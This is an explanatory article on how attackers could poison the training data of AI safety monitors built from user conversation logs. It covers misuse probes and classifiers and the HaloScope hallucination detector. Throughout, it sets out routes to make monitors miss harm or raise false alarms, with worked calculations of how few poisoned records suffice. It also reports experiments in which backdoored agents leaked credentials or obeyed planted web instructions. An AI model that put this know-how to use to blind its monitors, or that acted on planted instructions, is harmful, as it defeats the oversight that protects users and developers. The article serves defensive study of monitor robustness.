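# Poisoning risks when AI safety monitors are trained on user conversations

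## What are safety monitors, and why train them on user logs?

A safety monitor is a model that reads an AI system's inputs, outputs or internal activations and flags problems. AI companies run monitors alongside their chatbots and coding agents because nobody yet knows how to train the main model to refuse harmful requests reliably. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives this reason for Google's work on monitors. When a monitor flags a conversation, the company can cut off the reply, send the conversation to a slower, more accurate check, or alert its staff.

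Many monitors learn from labelled examples, some of which come from interaction logs, which are the stored records of users' prompts, the AI's responses, any feedback, and account data. Developers can see from these logs what people really send, but anyone with an account can add to them. Someone who wants a monitor to fail can write conversations in the hope that they end up in its training data. A company that trains on uncurated logs, in which no person has checked each record and its label, may not notice these conversations.

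### Text classifiers and activation probes

In one common design, a second language model reads the text of a conversation. Developers can prompt that model with a description of what to look for, or fine-tune it into a dedicated text classifier by continuing its training on examples labelled harmful or harmless. Fine-tuning can expose the monitor to poisoning because it learns the boundary between harmful and harmless from those examples. A prompted monitor has no training set of its own for an attacker to reach.

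*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) names the activation probe as the other common approach. Activations are the numbers that a language model computes at each of its layers as it processes each token (a word or a piece of one). An activation probe is a small classifier that reads those numbers. In its simplest form, the linear probe, it computes

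$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

where *x* is the list of activations for one token, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, *b* is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training sets *w* and *b* so that harmful examples score high and harmless ones score low.

Probes need almost no extra computation, since the watched model has already computed the activations. In an example from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a linear probe on all the layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter text classifier needs about 8 billion. Kramár and colleagues note that using a second, equally capable model to read every conversation could double the cost. Probes do give up some accuracy. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*,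 earlier work at Anthropic by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, found linear probes about as good as a stand-alone classifier 2% the size of the watched model.

Companies therefore combine the two designs. In the system that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5, a probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a fine-tuned text classifier, and the system then takes a weighted average of both scores. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a similar sequence for the company's internal traffic, in which activation probes run first and a model-based reviewer runs next. If an attacker could use poisoning to make the probe give low scores to some class of harmful exchange, the text classifier would never receive those exchanges, even if its own training were sound.

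### What monitors look for, and how they go wrong

A hallucination detector flags statements the AI made up, such as a citation to a court case that never took place. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) cites one example, a linear probe for invented entities that Obeso and colleagues built in 2025. A misuse detector flags users who seek help with serious harm, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and AI replies that provide it. A deception detector flags an AI that misleads its users or developers about what it is doing or why.

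These targets need very different labels. A fact-checker can usually confirm whether a court case exists. Labelling a request for attack code often requires judging the user's intent, since the user could be a criminal or an engineer testing the company network. It is also seldom possible to tell from a transcript alone whether an AI meant to deceive.

Whatever its target, a monitor can miss something harmful or flag something harmless. Suppose that it reads 10,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful:

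| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the monitor flags: 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. The false negative rate is the share of harmful items that it misses: 10 out of 100, or 10%. More than half of the 189 flags are false alarms despite the 1% false positive rate, because there are 99 times as many harmless conversations as harmful ones. Real systems have to do much better. A system that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built flagged 0.05% of queries in a month-long trial on live traffic.

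A monitor outputs a score, and its developers choose the threshold above which a score counts as a flag. A lower threshold catches more harm but raises more false alarms. Alfano and colleagues, who work at the AI company Reflection AI, report this tradeoff for their cyber-misuse probe. When they set the threshold to flag at most 1% of harmless conversations in a validation set, the probe caught 65.0% of harmful passages in the test data. When they allowed 5%, it caught 93.1%. A company's choice of threshold depends on which error it considers worse. Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks when they chose thresholds for the Gemini probes. An attacker obviously benefits from missed attacks, but could also benefit from a flood of false alarms, which might push the company to raise the threshold or switch the monitor off.

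### Poisoning a monitor

Poisoning means placing records in training data to change what the trained model does. The poisoning rate is the share of training records that the attacker supplied, and it means little unless the dataset is specified. Fifty poisoned conversations are a tiny share of a large company's logs, but if all fifty are selected for a fine-tuning set of 1,000, they make up 5% of it.

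Some poisoned data makes a monitor laxer or stricter about a whole topic. Other poisoned data teaches it a backdoor, a hidden rule that acts only when a chosen feature is present. The monitor works as before on everything else, so ordinary accuracy tests tend not to reveal the backdoor. In a jailbreak, an attacker words a request so that the safeguards fail to stop it. Poisoning instead changes the monitor itself, and the change lasts until someone retrains the monitor on clean data.

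A poisoned monitor is a different problem from a poisoned chat model, though the two are easy to confuse. Researchers at Anthropic studied "sleeper agents", models with a backdoor that makes them write insecure code under one condition, and found that a probe on the model's activations separated the insecure cases from the normal ones almost perfectly. In that experiment, the backdoor was in the model, and the probe monitoring it was sound. When the monitor is poisoned instead, it fails even though the chat model may behave just as its developers intended.

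Far less work exists on poisoned monitors. The clearest example is an April 2026 study on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*. The researchers poisoned fine-tuning data to install a backdoor in a misuse monitor, then examined what it takes for that backdoor to escape black-box red-teaming, in which testers attack the monitor by sending inputs and seeing the results but cannot look inside it.

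### Why logs attract developers

Good labels are expensive. For the Gemini probes, cybersecurity experts curated and labelled the short attack prompts and a set of harmless prompts that resemble attacks. Alfano and colleagues needed far more labels, because detection was still improving, with no clear plateau, as the training set approached a million labelled passages. Hardly any company will pay experts to read that much. Raw logs supply text in bulk but without expert labels, so developers can use a user's complaint or another model's verdict instead. In self-training, developers retrain a model on new data that it has labelled itself.

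A company could instead have a language model write all of its training conversations. Synthetic conversations are cheap to produce and need little labeling work, because the developer has asked for either a harmful or a harmless one. But they differ from what users send. At a fixed threshold, the Reflection AI probe caught 92.1% of harmful synthetic sessions but only 72.7% of harmful sessions from deployment, and it flagged harmless deployment sessions about six times as often as harmless synthetic ones (1.32% against 0.21%). More than half of its training conversations came from deployment, so a probe trained only on synthetic conversations would presumably have done worse.

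Kramár and colleagues tested how probes perform when inputs in use differ in kind from the training data, which engineers call distribution shift. One probe, trained on short prompts, missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of attacks placed in very long prompts. Training the same design on long prompts cut the 88% to 1.3%, at 22 times the training cost. A redesigned probe missed only 3.0% of these attacks, though it was trained without long prompts. But it still missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns and 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as part of a story. They conclude that a probe needs both a suitable design and varied training data to generalize well.

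What users and attackers send also changes over time. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested Anthropic's previous generation of misuse monitors further and found two families of attack that could get past them. They remark that attackers typically respond to a working defence with a new method. A monitor that is never updated becomes less effective, as researchers have measured for jailbreak detection. Fresh logs are the natural place to look for new attacks, and methods such as Rapid Response, which generates many training examples from a few reported attacks, depend on someone finding those attacks first. Logs are useful for this because outsiders write them, but that also means attackers can use them to poison the training data.

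### What companies say about their training data

Anthropic has made the most direct statement that users' chats help to improve its monitors. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), published on 28 August, asked people on the Free, Pro and Max plans whether the company could use their data to improve its Claude models. Anthropic promised that participation would make its systems for detecting harmful content "more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations". The change covers new and resumed chats and coding sessions, and excludes business customers and developers who use Claude through its API. Anthropic keeps participants' data, and any feedback that users submit, for up to five years, and does not train future models on conversations that users delete.

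Those terms cover the free plan, so an attacker could contribute chats without paying. The same chats may be used to improve both Claude and its monitors, so one poisoned record could in principle reach either. However, the announcement does not specify whether "help improve" means training a classifier on the chats, using them to set a threshold, or only testing on them. It does mention automated tools that filter or obscure sensitive data, but their stated purpose is privacy, and there is no reason to expect a filter that removes names and addresses to catch poisoned data.

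Anthropic's best-known monitors were instead trained mainly on synthetic data. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained two text classifiers, one for users' inputs and one for the model's outputs. They used a "constitution", a written set of rules about permitted and forbidden content, to guide the generation of examples, then varied these examples and added large pools of harmless text. The successor system of January 2026 also relied on synthetic data, but Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set their experimental thresholds on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They also tested their probes on exchanges from red-teamers (people hired or rewarded to attack the system) "whose exchanges were never used for classifier training", which implies that other red-teamers' exchanges were. They list training data closer to production traffic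 as a possible future improvement. This suggests that consumer chats played little part in these classifiers some four months after the new terms, though they may have been used to train other detectors, such as those for the scams and abuse mentioned in the August announcement.

At Google, Kramár and colleagues trained their probes partly on random traffic from one Gemini-based product, after removing personal data, and used traffic from a different product for validation and testing. This traffic served as harmless examples, while the attack examples came from experts or synthetic generation. If traffic is labeled harmless because of its source, and nobody reads each prompt, an attacker's harmful prompts could enter the training set labeled as harmless. Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed the probes Google has deployed, but this doesn't establish whether the deployed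 versions were trained on the same mixture.

Alfano and colleagues drew most heavily on real use. Their probe monitors Beam, Reflection AI's language model, and was trained on 52,387 conversations. Of these, 27,994 (53%) came from deployment data, 17,212 from an automated attacker the team built, and 7,181 from two outside vendors, Gray Swan and Handshake. It is unclear whose deployment the data came from, because the paper's abstract mentions only automated red-teaming and vendors as sources, and some of the recorded conversations came from models other than Beam.

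A language model produced all the labels. It first divided each conversation into passages, each covering one request, action or explanation. It then applied a fixed graph of questions about the company's cyber policy to each passage. Where an answer was uncertain, it moved to more specific questions or followed both branches. A passage received a label only if every remaining branch led to the same verdict. The other passages stayed in the conversation as unlabelled context. The procedure produced 1,041,072 labelled passages, 233,735 of them harmful.

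Leaving disputed passages unlabelled is a sensible guard against ordinary ambiguity, but it should do less against poisoning, because an attacker would aim for passages that the labelling model mislabels with full agreement. Some of these errors probably exist already in data that, as far as anyone knows, nobody has tried to poison. Alfano and colleagues manually reviewed passages that the labelling model had labelled harmless but the probe had flagged, within conversations that contained harm elsewhere, and many did appear harmful.

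These accounts all concern misuse, and none describes a hallucination or deception detector trained on customers' conversations, so the risk to those monitors is inferred from how they work. Some deception monitors may be harder for the public to influence. The system OpenAI described in October 2026 monitors the company's internal traffic, and the company evaluates and improves it using recorded incidents, simulated attacks, red-teaming and audits of that traffic. Ordinary users don't write most of this material.

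## What can an attacker put into the logs, and how much is enough?

Several people and systems contribute to each record in an interaction log. The user types the prompt and may rate the answer, the AI model generates the response, and the company's systems add the account and the time. Later, a person, another model or a simple rule labels the record as an example of harm or not. An attacker with an ordinary account can choose some of these parts but only influence the others.

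| Part of the record | Who produces it | What an ordinary user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The user | Choose every word |
| Response | The AI model | Steer it through the prompt |
| Feedback | The user | Choose it freely, including falsely |
| Account data | The company's systems, partly from what the user enters | Choose some details, or open more accounts |
| Web pages and tool results (agents only) | Outside parties | Plant text where an agent may read it |
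| Training label | A reviewer, another model, a rule, or the user's feedback | Influence it through the other parts |

The label usually matters most. A monitor learns from text paired with labels, so a harmful conversation labelled "harmful" is a useful training example. To make the monitor miss something, an attacker usually needs harmful text labelled "harmless". If a company labels traffic as harmless because of its source, the attacker only needs to submit a harmful prompt. If the company turns ratings or complaints into labels, the user chooses the label directly. If another model assigns the labels, as at Reflection AI, the attacker has to find text that this model mislabels. An employee who can edit the training set faces none of these obstacles, so experiments that assume an insider show roughly the most that a user could achieve.

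### Poisoning through prompts and ratings

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack on a chat model that learns from users' ratings, not on a monitor. The attacker could choose prompts and ratings, but every response had to be one the model itself would give. So the attacker wrote prompts that led the model to make a false statement some of the time, and gave a positive rating whenever it did.

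The requirement that the model write the response was a weak obstacle. With prompts of this kind, Qwen 2.5-7B produced the attacker's statement 47% of the time and Zephyr-7B-beta 68% of the time. GPT-5, a much stronger model that the researchers used only for this check, produced it 43% of the time.

The main experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, trained on 2,000 simulated feedback records. Of these, 10% were poisoned and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary ratings. The model was then given multiple-choice questions that contained none of the attacker's wording. It accepted a false claim about an invented animal 5% of the time before the attack and 51% afterwards, or 65% in a stronger version of the attack. For false financial news, acceptance rose from 34% to about 81%. The model also chose insecure code over a secure alternative in 53% of multiple-choice tests, and wrote the insecure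 pattern in 60% of open-ended coding tasks. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a routine check of overall quality would have missed the attack.

The effect was much weaker when the researchers asked open questions about the animal or the news. The model went back to its original answers when it was trained on 1,000 to 5,000 records with 10% to 40% of them poisoned. It gave the false answer only after training on 10,000 records, half of them poisoned, and then in 16% of cases. A second training method, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, also had small effects of 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open answers. An attacker who could write the training records directly reached 97% in multiple choice and 93% in open answers.

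Nobody has run this experiment on a monitor. The attack might work well there, because a monitor chooses between two answers, flag or no flag, much as in the multiple-choice tests where the attack did best. But a thumbs-up means that the user liked an answer, and it can corrupt a monitor's labels only if the developer treats it as a sign that the answer was accurate or harmless. In that case, one patient person could produce the 200 poisoned records used in the main experiments, unless the developer caps how many records it takes from each account.

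### Web pages in agents' logs

Logs of AI agents contain text that neither the user nor the model wrote. An agent that browses the web or calls software tools records what it reads, so someone who controls a web page can add text to the log without having an account. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested in *Malice in Agentland* whether such text can corrupt a model trained on the records. A strong "teacher" agent carried out tasks, and a smaller "student" agent learned to imitate the teacher's recorded actions. The researchers planted instructions in a tool's output and in the hidden parts of web pages. When the teacher obeyed them, its record showed it sending private information to an outsider, and the student learned to do the same.

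In the tool-use experiment, 200 of 4,000 training records (5%) were poisoned, and the trained student leaked data in every test where the planted text appeared again. In the web experiment, 1,242 of about 54,000 records (2.3%) were poisoned, and the trained student leaked data in 92% of such tests. Before training, the students followed the planted text in only 17% and 41% of tests, respectively, so training on the records accounts for much of the effect.

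Filters missed many of the poisoned records. The poisoned web records had already passed two checks by language models, one that assigned a goal to each record and one that judged whether the actions fitted the goal. Boisvert and colleagues then ran four off-the-shelf guardrail models over the training data. The best one caught 69% of the poisoned web records with no false alarms, but none of the others caught more than 7%. Even the best model would have left more than 370 poisoned records in the data, and 225 were enough for a measurable effect when the researchers poisoned the web data directly.

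A monitor trained on the same records would learn from the label each record received, rather than imitate the agent. An attacker who plants a page therefore also needs the labeller to mark the resulting record as harmless. That could happen if the labeller mainly checks whether the agent finished its task, because an agent can finish a task and leak data along the way.

### What the attacker wants

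Operators of email spam filters faced these problems long before chatbot monitors existed, and their history includes an example of each of the three main aims.

An attacker may want the monitor to miss a kind of harmful material, which could be a whole topic or anything that carries a secret feature. Email services have faced a similar attack because they let users mark messages as "not spam" and train their filters on these reports. *Spam or Ham?* (Ramachandran and colleagues, 2011) examined four months of reports at a large webmail provider. Spammers were using hijacked accounts to mark their own messages as "not spam", and the researchers' method identified tens of thousands of previously undetected accounts that were filing fraudulent reports. In 2018 Elie Bursztein of Google wrote that Gmail had faced at least four large campaigns of this sort between late November 2017 and early 2018.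 These campaigns are the closest real precedent for poisoning a monitor through feedback, since the attackers used only a button that every user has.

Another aim is to cause false alarms on a chosen group, such as security researchers, speakers of a particular language or a competitor's customers. Nelson and colleagues demonstrated an equivalent attack in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008) against SpamBayes, a filter that learned how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. They sent it messages containing words likely to appear in one particular legitimate email, such as a rival's bid for a contract. The attack needed no false labels, because the filter's owner would correctly label these messages as spam and the filter would then block the legitimate email when it arrived.

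The third aim is to make the monitor generally unreliable. Nelson and colleagues did this to the spam filter SpamBayes by filling their spam with a very wide range of ordinary words, so that the filter came to associate normal language with spam. Controlling 1% of the training messages was enough to make the filter useless. An attacker who did the same to a safety monitor could hope that the company would loosen it or give up on it.

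The 1% figure does not carry over to modern monitors because SpamBayes, unlike them, was a simple word-counting program. But the precedents show that outsiders will work to corrupt a detector when they profit from its mistakes.

### From the log to the training set

Suppose an attacker places 100 records in a log of one million, a poisoning rate of 0.01%. A company will rarely retrain a monitor on the whole log, so the poisoning rate of the retraining set depends on how the company selects records. If it draws 5,000 at random, it will pick up 0.5 poisoned records on average, with a 61% chance of picking up none. If it instead uses a selection rule that chooses 5,000 records including all 100 poisoned ones, the poisoning rate of the retraining set is 2%, or 200 times that of the log.

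Most conversations are harmless and easy to classify, so a random sample teaches the monitor little. Developers prefer conversations that users complained about, that were hard for the monitor to score, or that look like a new kind of attack. A user can affect all of these properties. Some pipelines also multiply the conversations they select, as *Rapid Poison* (2026) shows for reported attacks. Other steps work against the attacker. For example, removing near-duplicates could reduce 100 copies of one conversation to a single record. To know its exposure, a company therefore has to estimate the poisoning rate in the final training set, which can be hundreds of times higher or lower than the rate in the logs.

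### Does the number of poisoned records matter, or their share?

The best-known evidence on backdoors suggests that a large company's honest data will not drown out the poison. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models received more text, as is normal, so the largest saw over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught the model to produce gibberish whenever a chosen feature was present. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

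They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to how developers make a monitor. The backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the ordinary data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. However, the ordinary data consisted of harmless instructions, and the number of clean harmful requests, which the model learned to refuse, always equalled the number of poisoned ones. The experiment therefore does not show what happens when a dataset contains many thousands of correctly labelled harmful examples, as a misuse monitor's dataset does. *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a safety monitor directly and found that a small, roughly fixed number of mislabelled examples was enough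 to install a backdoor regardless of training set size, though it assumed an insider who could write the labels.

A later replication also found that installing a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned examples, but that their share of the dataset affects how well the backdoor stays hidden. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an agent 161 times, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. The backdoor made the agent send out the user's credentials alongside its normal work. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when they made up nearly half the dataset, and installation became common from about 1,000. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 backdoored agents misbehaved on at most 2% of ordinary requests. When they did outnumber them, only 7 of 27 agents stayed within that limit.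 A user who adds records to a large log will almost never outnumber the honest ones, so the loss of secrecy at high shares gives a defender little help.

The figure of 250 does not hold for every attack. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a harder behaviour, in which an agent runs an attacker's command. The backdoor also had to survive several later stages of clean training. They counted an attack as successful on a prompt if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts. The next table compares their results for one kind of backdoor with those of the other experiments.

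| Experiment | Behaviour planted | Little or no effect | Clear effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Producing gibberish | 100 documents | 250 documents |
| Boisvert and colleagues, direct poisoning | Leaking data through a tool | 40 records (0% success), 80 records (1%) | 100 records (97%) |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Leaking credentials without mentioning it | Fewer than 750 examples | About 1,000 examples |
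| Hu and colleagues | Running a command after clean later training | 2,500 documents (1.4% of prompts) | About 500,000 documents (20%) |

Hu and colleagues kept the size of the training corpus fixed, so the number of poisoned records and their share of the corpus fell together, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. It does show that the amount of poison needed varies enormously with the behaviour and the training. Boisvert and colleagues found that attack success jumped sharply between 80 and 100 poisoned records, so a test with slightly too little poison can make a vulnerable system look safe. Chance also affects the result near such a boundary. In one setting, Pallakonda and colleagues repeated the same training with four random seeds, and attack success ranged from 23% to 99.7% while the training loss, the usual measure of how training is going, was almost identical.

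### Why a large dataset may not dilute the poison

A small calculation shows how the size of the dataset can drop out altogether. Take a monitor that adds up evidence into a harm logit, a number that the function σ turns into a probability of harm. Suppose that a rare feature appears in *m* poisoned records and nowhere else. All *m* carry the label "harmless", but their other features give a logit of +4, which corresponds to a harm probability of 98%. Hold the weights of those other features fixed, and let training choose only *w*, the weight of the rare feature. It minimises

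$$m\log\left(1+e^{4+w}\right)+\frac{w^2}{2}$$

The first term is the training loss summed over the poisoned records, and it is large when the monitor scores them as harmful. The second term is a penalty that discourages large weights. The clean records do not appear in the formula, because they lack the feature and *w* has no effect on their scores. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$w=-m\,\sigma(4+w)$$

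With *m* = 8 the solution is *w* = −4. The logit falls to 0 and the harm probability to 50%.

| Poisoned records (*m*) | Weight of the rare feature (*w*) | Predicted harm probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 98% |
| 4 | −2.96 | 74% |
| 8 | −4.00 | 50% |
| 16 | −4.84 | 30% |
| 32 | −5.56 | 17% |
| 128 | −6.87 | 5% |

These figures are the same whether the dataset has ten thousand records or ten million. The first few records cause most of the damage, because the later ones have less error left to correct. The example is artificial, but scikit-learn, a popular software library, uses the same formula, a summed loss with this penalty, by default for logistic regression, the standard way to train a linear probe.

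The result depends on the feature being absent from clean data. If 32 correctly labelled harmful records also contain it and have the same logit of +4, then 32 poisoned records lower the harm probability to only 56%, instead of 17%. With 320 such clean records, the probability stays at 91%. Only clean data that contains the attacker's feature protects the monitor, and a defender seldom knows which feature that is.

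Fixing the other weights is a simplification too. In real training they can all move, and a model trained on poisoned records could link the wrong label to the rare feature or to everything else in those records. Clean records of the same kind remove that ambiguity because they show the everyday features with their true labels. More clean data can therefore make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found this effect in several systems, including a small image classifier, which is closer to a monitor than a chat model is. When they trained it on 500 handwritten digits with a false label and a small added patch, the patch caused it to give that label to 9.8% of digits of kinds that they had never poisoned. Adding 9,000 clean digits of the same kinds as the poisoned ones raised the figure to 60.5%.

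In a language model, 5,000 poisoned examples had no effect on their own, but the backdoor worked 72% of the time once the researchers mixed in 100,000 matching clean examples. They propose a simple regression model in which the strength of the backdoor, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

Here *n*ₚ is the number of poisoned examples, *n*꜀ is the number of clean ones, and *q* measures how closely the clean examples match the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* describe how strongly training resists changing the model. With the paper's illustrative values (*a* = 50, *c* = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of 0.03. Adding 100,000 perfectly matching clean examples raises it to 0.76. With the same clean data but only 500 poisoned examples, the strength is 0.25, so an attacker still needs a minimum number of poisoned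 examples.

The experiments are a reason not to clear a suspicious batch of logs by training a test monitor on that batch alone, because the batch may look harmless until the developer combines it with the rest of the data. However, the experiments used small models and poison that the researchers built themselves, and a large enough amount of poison can work without any clean data.

The type of monitor may also affect how much poison an attacker needs. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) presents a theory in which the attacker's success depends on both the share of poison and the strength of the hidden feature. An attacker who cuts the share of poison by a factor of 100 needs a feature ten times as strong to backdoor a linear model, but only about three times as strong to backdoor a model that learns its own features. An activation probe is usually linear,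 while a fine-tuned text classifier learns features, so by this theory the classifier would be easier to backdoor. The theory does not quite fit either case, because a user picks words and cannot directly set how strongly those words show up in a model's activations.

False alarms are harder for an attacker to cause when the company labels conversations correctly. Suppose an attacker sends plainly harmful conversations that contain a feature typical of some group, and the company labels them harmful. The monitor already gives them a 98% probability of harm, so training on them changes it little. In the model above, a harmless conversation from that group would score 2.6% instead of 1.8% after 32 such records, and only 13.5% after 1,000. SpamBayes was more vulnerable because it counted words in every spam message, including those it already recognised. But if the attacker can get harmless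 conversations from the group labelled as harmful, eight records are again enough to bring the score to 50%.

### Where the share does matter

Many training programs minimise the average loss instead of the sum. If the penalty stays fixed while the dataset grows, each record has less influence. With a penalty of 0.001 × *w*²/2, the poisoned records in the example must make up 0.8% of the dataset to bring the harm probability to 50%. That is 8 records in 1,000, but 8,000 in a million. So whether an attacker needs a certain number of poisoned records or a certain share of the dataset can depend on a technical choice that the developer may have made without thinking about poisoning. Fine-tuning a language model does not follow either formula exactly. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned examples, which would explain why the count mattered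 in their experiments.

A monitor's threshold also depends on the attacker's share of the logs. Suppose a developer sets the threshold so that the monitor flags at most 100 (1%) of 10,000 logged conversations presumed harmless. If 200 of them are harmful ones from an attacker, and the monitor gives these the highest scores, the developer will have to set the threshold high enough to let half of them through. In a set of a million conversations, the same 200 would barely change the threshold.

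Experiments also suggest that the share of poisoned data matters more than the count when the attacker wants a broad change rather than a hidden rule. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used innocuous-looking training answers to give a chat model a favourable attitude to a chosen subject. With 40% of the data poisoned, 2,000 poisoned examples worked as well as 4,000. The paper contrasts this with the result of Souly and colleagues, but the difference may come from the type of attack. A general attitude isn't tied to a rare feature, so clean examples of the same kind directly counteract the poisoned ones. Even for backdoors, a constant number of poisoned examples isn't always enough. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work by Rando and Tramèr in which poisoning less than about 5% of a chat model's preference data failed to produce a backdoor that worked on all requests.

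For an attacker who wants general unreliability, the share of poisoned data is probably the better guide. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, prove that under smooth conditions, with an averaged loss, a small share of poison ε shifts a model's parameters in proportion to ε. The extra error on clean data is then proportional to ε². In their training runs, the damage followed a different, non-integer power of ε that varied with model size and training length, which they attribute to rare, extreme examples in real data. Neither the theory nor the runs concern monitors. If the smooth case did hold for a monitor, the selection step described earlier would make the shift in its parameters 200 times as large and the extra error 40,000 times as large, because it raised the poisoning rate from 0.01% of the log to 2% of the retraining set.

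## How could poisoned conversations mislead a hallucination detector?

To train a hallucination detector on labelled examples, someone has to check each answer against a reliable source, and repeat much of that work when a new model makes new mistakes. *HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024) proposed training instead on the unlabelled answers that a deployed chatbot gives its users.

HaloScope infers labels from how the activations of all the logged answers spread out, so anyone whose conversations enter the training data has a small influence on every label. The method doesn't use existing labels that an attacker could falsify, or a labelling model that an attacker could fool.

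### How HaloScope labels answers

HaloScope runs each question and answer through the language model and records the activations at the last token, at one chosen layer. Each answer becomes a point *f* in a space with thousands of dimensions. Subtracting the average of all the points centres the cloud on zero. The method then finds the top singular direction, which is the direction along which the cloud spreads out most:

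$$v_1=\arg\max_{\|v\|=1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\langle f_i,v\rangle^2$$

Here ⟨*fᵢ*, *v*⟩ is the projection of answer *i*, or how far it lies from the centre along the direction *v*. The next direction is the one at right angles to the first with the most remaining spread, and so on up to *k* directions. Each answer then gets a score:

$$\zeta_i=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sigma_j\langle f_i,v_j\rangle^2$$

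The weight σⱼ is the square root of the sum of squared projections along direction *j*, so directions with more spread get more weight. Answers that score above a threshold get the label "hallucinated", and the rest get "truthful". The last step trains a small neural network on these labels to detect hallucinations in new answers.

Du and colleagues assume that most answers are truthful and near the centre, while hallucinated answers are further out. If so, hallucinations cause most of the spread, and the direction of greatest spread identifies them. But the calculation does not measure truth, so it finds that direction whatever causes the spread.

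HaloScope's best-known test used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that often draw out popular misconceptions. The metric was AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random hallucinated answer as more suspicious than a random truthful one. Random guessing would score 50%. With answers from the chat version of LLaMA-2-7B, HaloScope scored 78.64%, close to the 81.04% of a classifier trained on the same answers with full labels.

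Du and colleagues tested HaloScope on short factual questions in one format, not on real user logs. They set aside a quarter of the questions for testing and 100 for validation, and used the model's answers to the remaining 512 in place of an unlabelled log. Real users also ask for poems, code and translations, in many languages, and the largest spread in a real log could easily come from one of those differences. HaloScope also needs some labels. Du and colleagues used the 100 labelled validation pairs to choose the layer, the number of directions and the threshold.

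Later results are less encouraging and suggest that HaloScope can do poorly even without an attacker. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detection methods on four newer models. On question answering, HaloScope's average AUROC was between 57% and 61%, depending on the model, while SAPLMA, a classifier trained on labelled answers, scored between 74% and 81%.

### Adding an attacker to the mixture

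Du and colleagues describe the unlabelled answers as a mixture of truthful and hallucinated text, in which π is the share of hallucinations:

$$P_{\text{unlabelled}}=(1-\pi)P_{\text{true}}+\pi P_{\text{hal}}$$

An attacker adds a third part. If ε is the poisoning rate of the detector's training set, the mixture becomes

$$P_{\text{log}}=(1-\varepsilon)\left[(1-\pi)P_{\text{true}}+\pi P_{\text{hal}}\right]+\varepsilon P_{\text{att}}$$

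The attacker's answers can be true, false or a mixture of both, because they mislead the detector through the positions of their activations. A fact-checker who read every poisoned record might therefore find nothing wrong.

As an invented example, suppose the log holds 1,000 answers, each a point in two dimensions instead of thousands. The 900 truthful answers scatter around the centre with a variance of 1 on each axis. The 100 hallucinated answers are split evenly between +5 and −5 on axis 1 and have a variance of 1 on axis 2. The squared coordinates add up to 900 + 100 × 25 = 3,400 on axis 1 and 900 + 100 = 1,000 on axis 2. If HaloScope uses a single direction, it therefore picks axis 1. Ignoring the constant weight, every hallucinated answer scores 25, and truthful answers score 1 on average.

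Now an attacker adds 25 answers that lie at +10 or −10 on axis 2, split as evenly as possible, and at zero on axis 1. Each adds 100 to the sum for axis 2, which rises to 3,500. The top direction switches to axis 2, where truthful and hallucinated answers have the same spread, so their scores no longer differ.

| Poisoned answers | Share of training set | Sum of squares, axis 1 | Sum of squares, axis 2 | AUROC of the score |
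|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3,400 | 1,000 | Almost 100% |
| 25 at distance 10 | 2.4% | 3,400 | 3,500 | 50% |
| 25 at distance 5 | 2.4% | 3,400 | 1,625 | Almost 100% |
| 97 at distance 5 | 8.8% | 3,400 | 3,425 | 50% |

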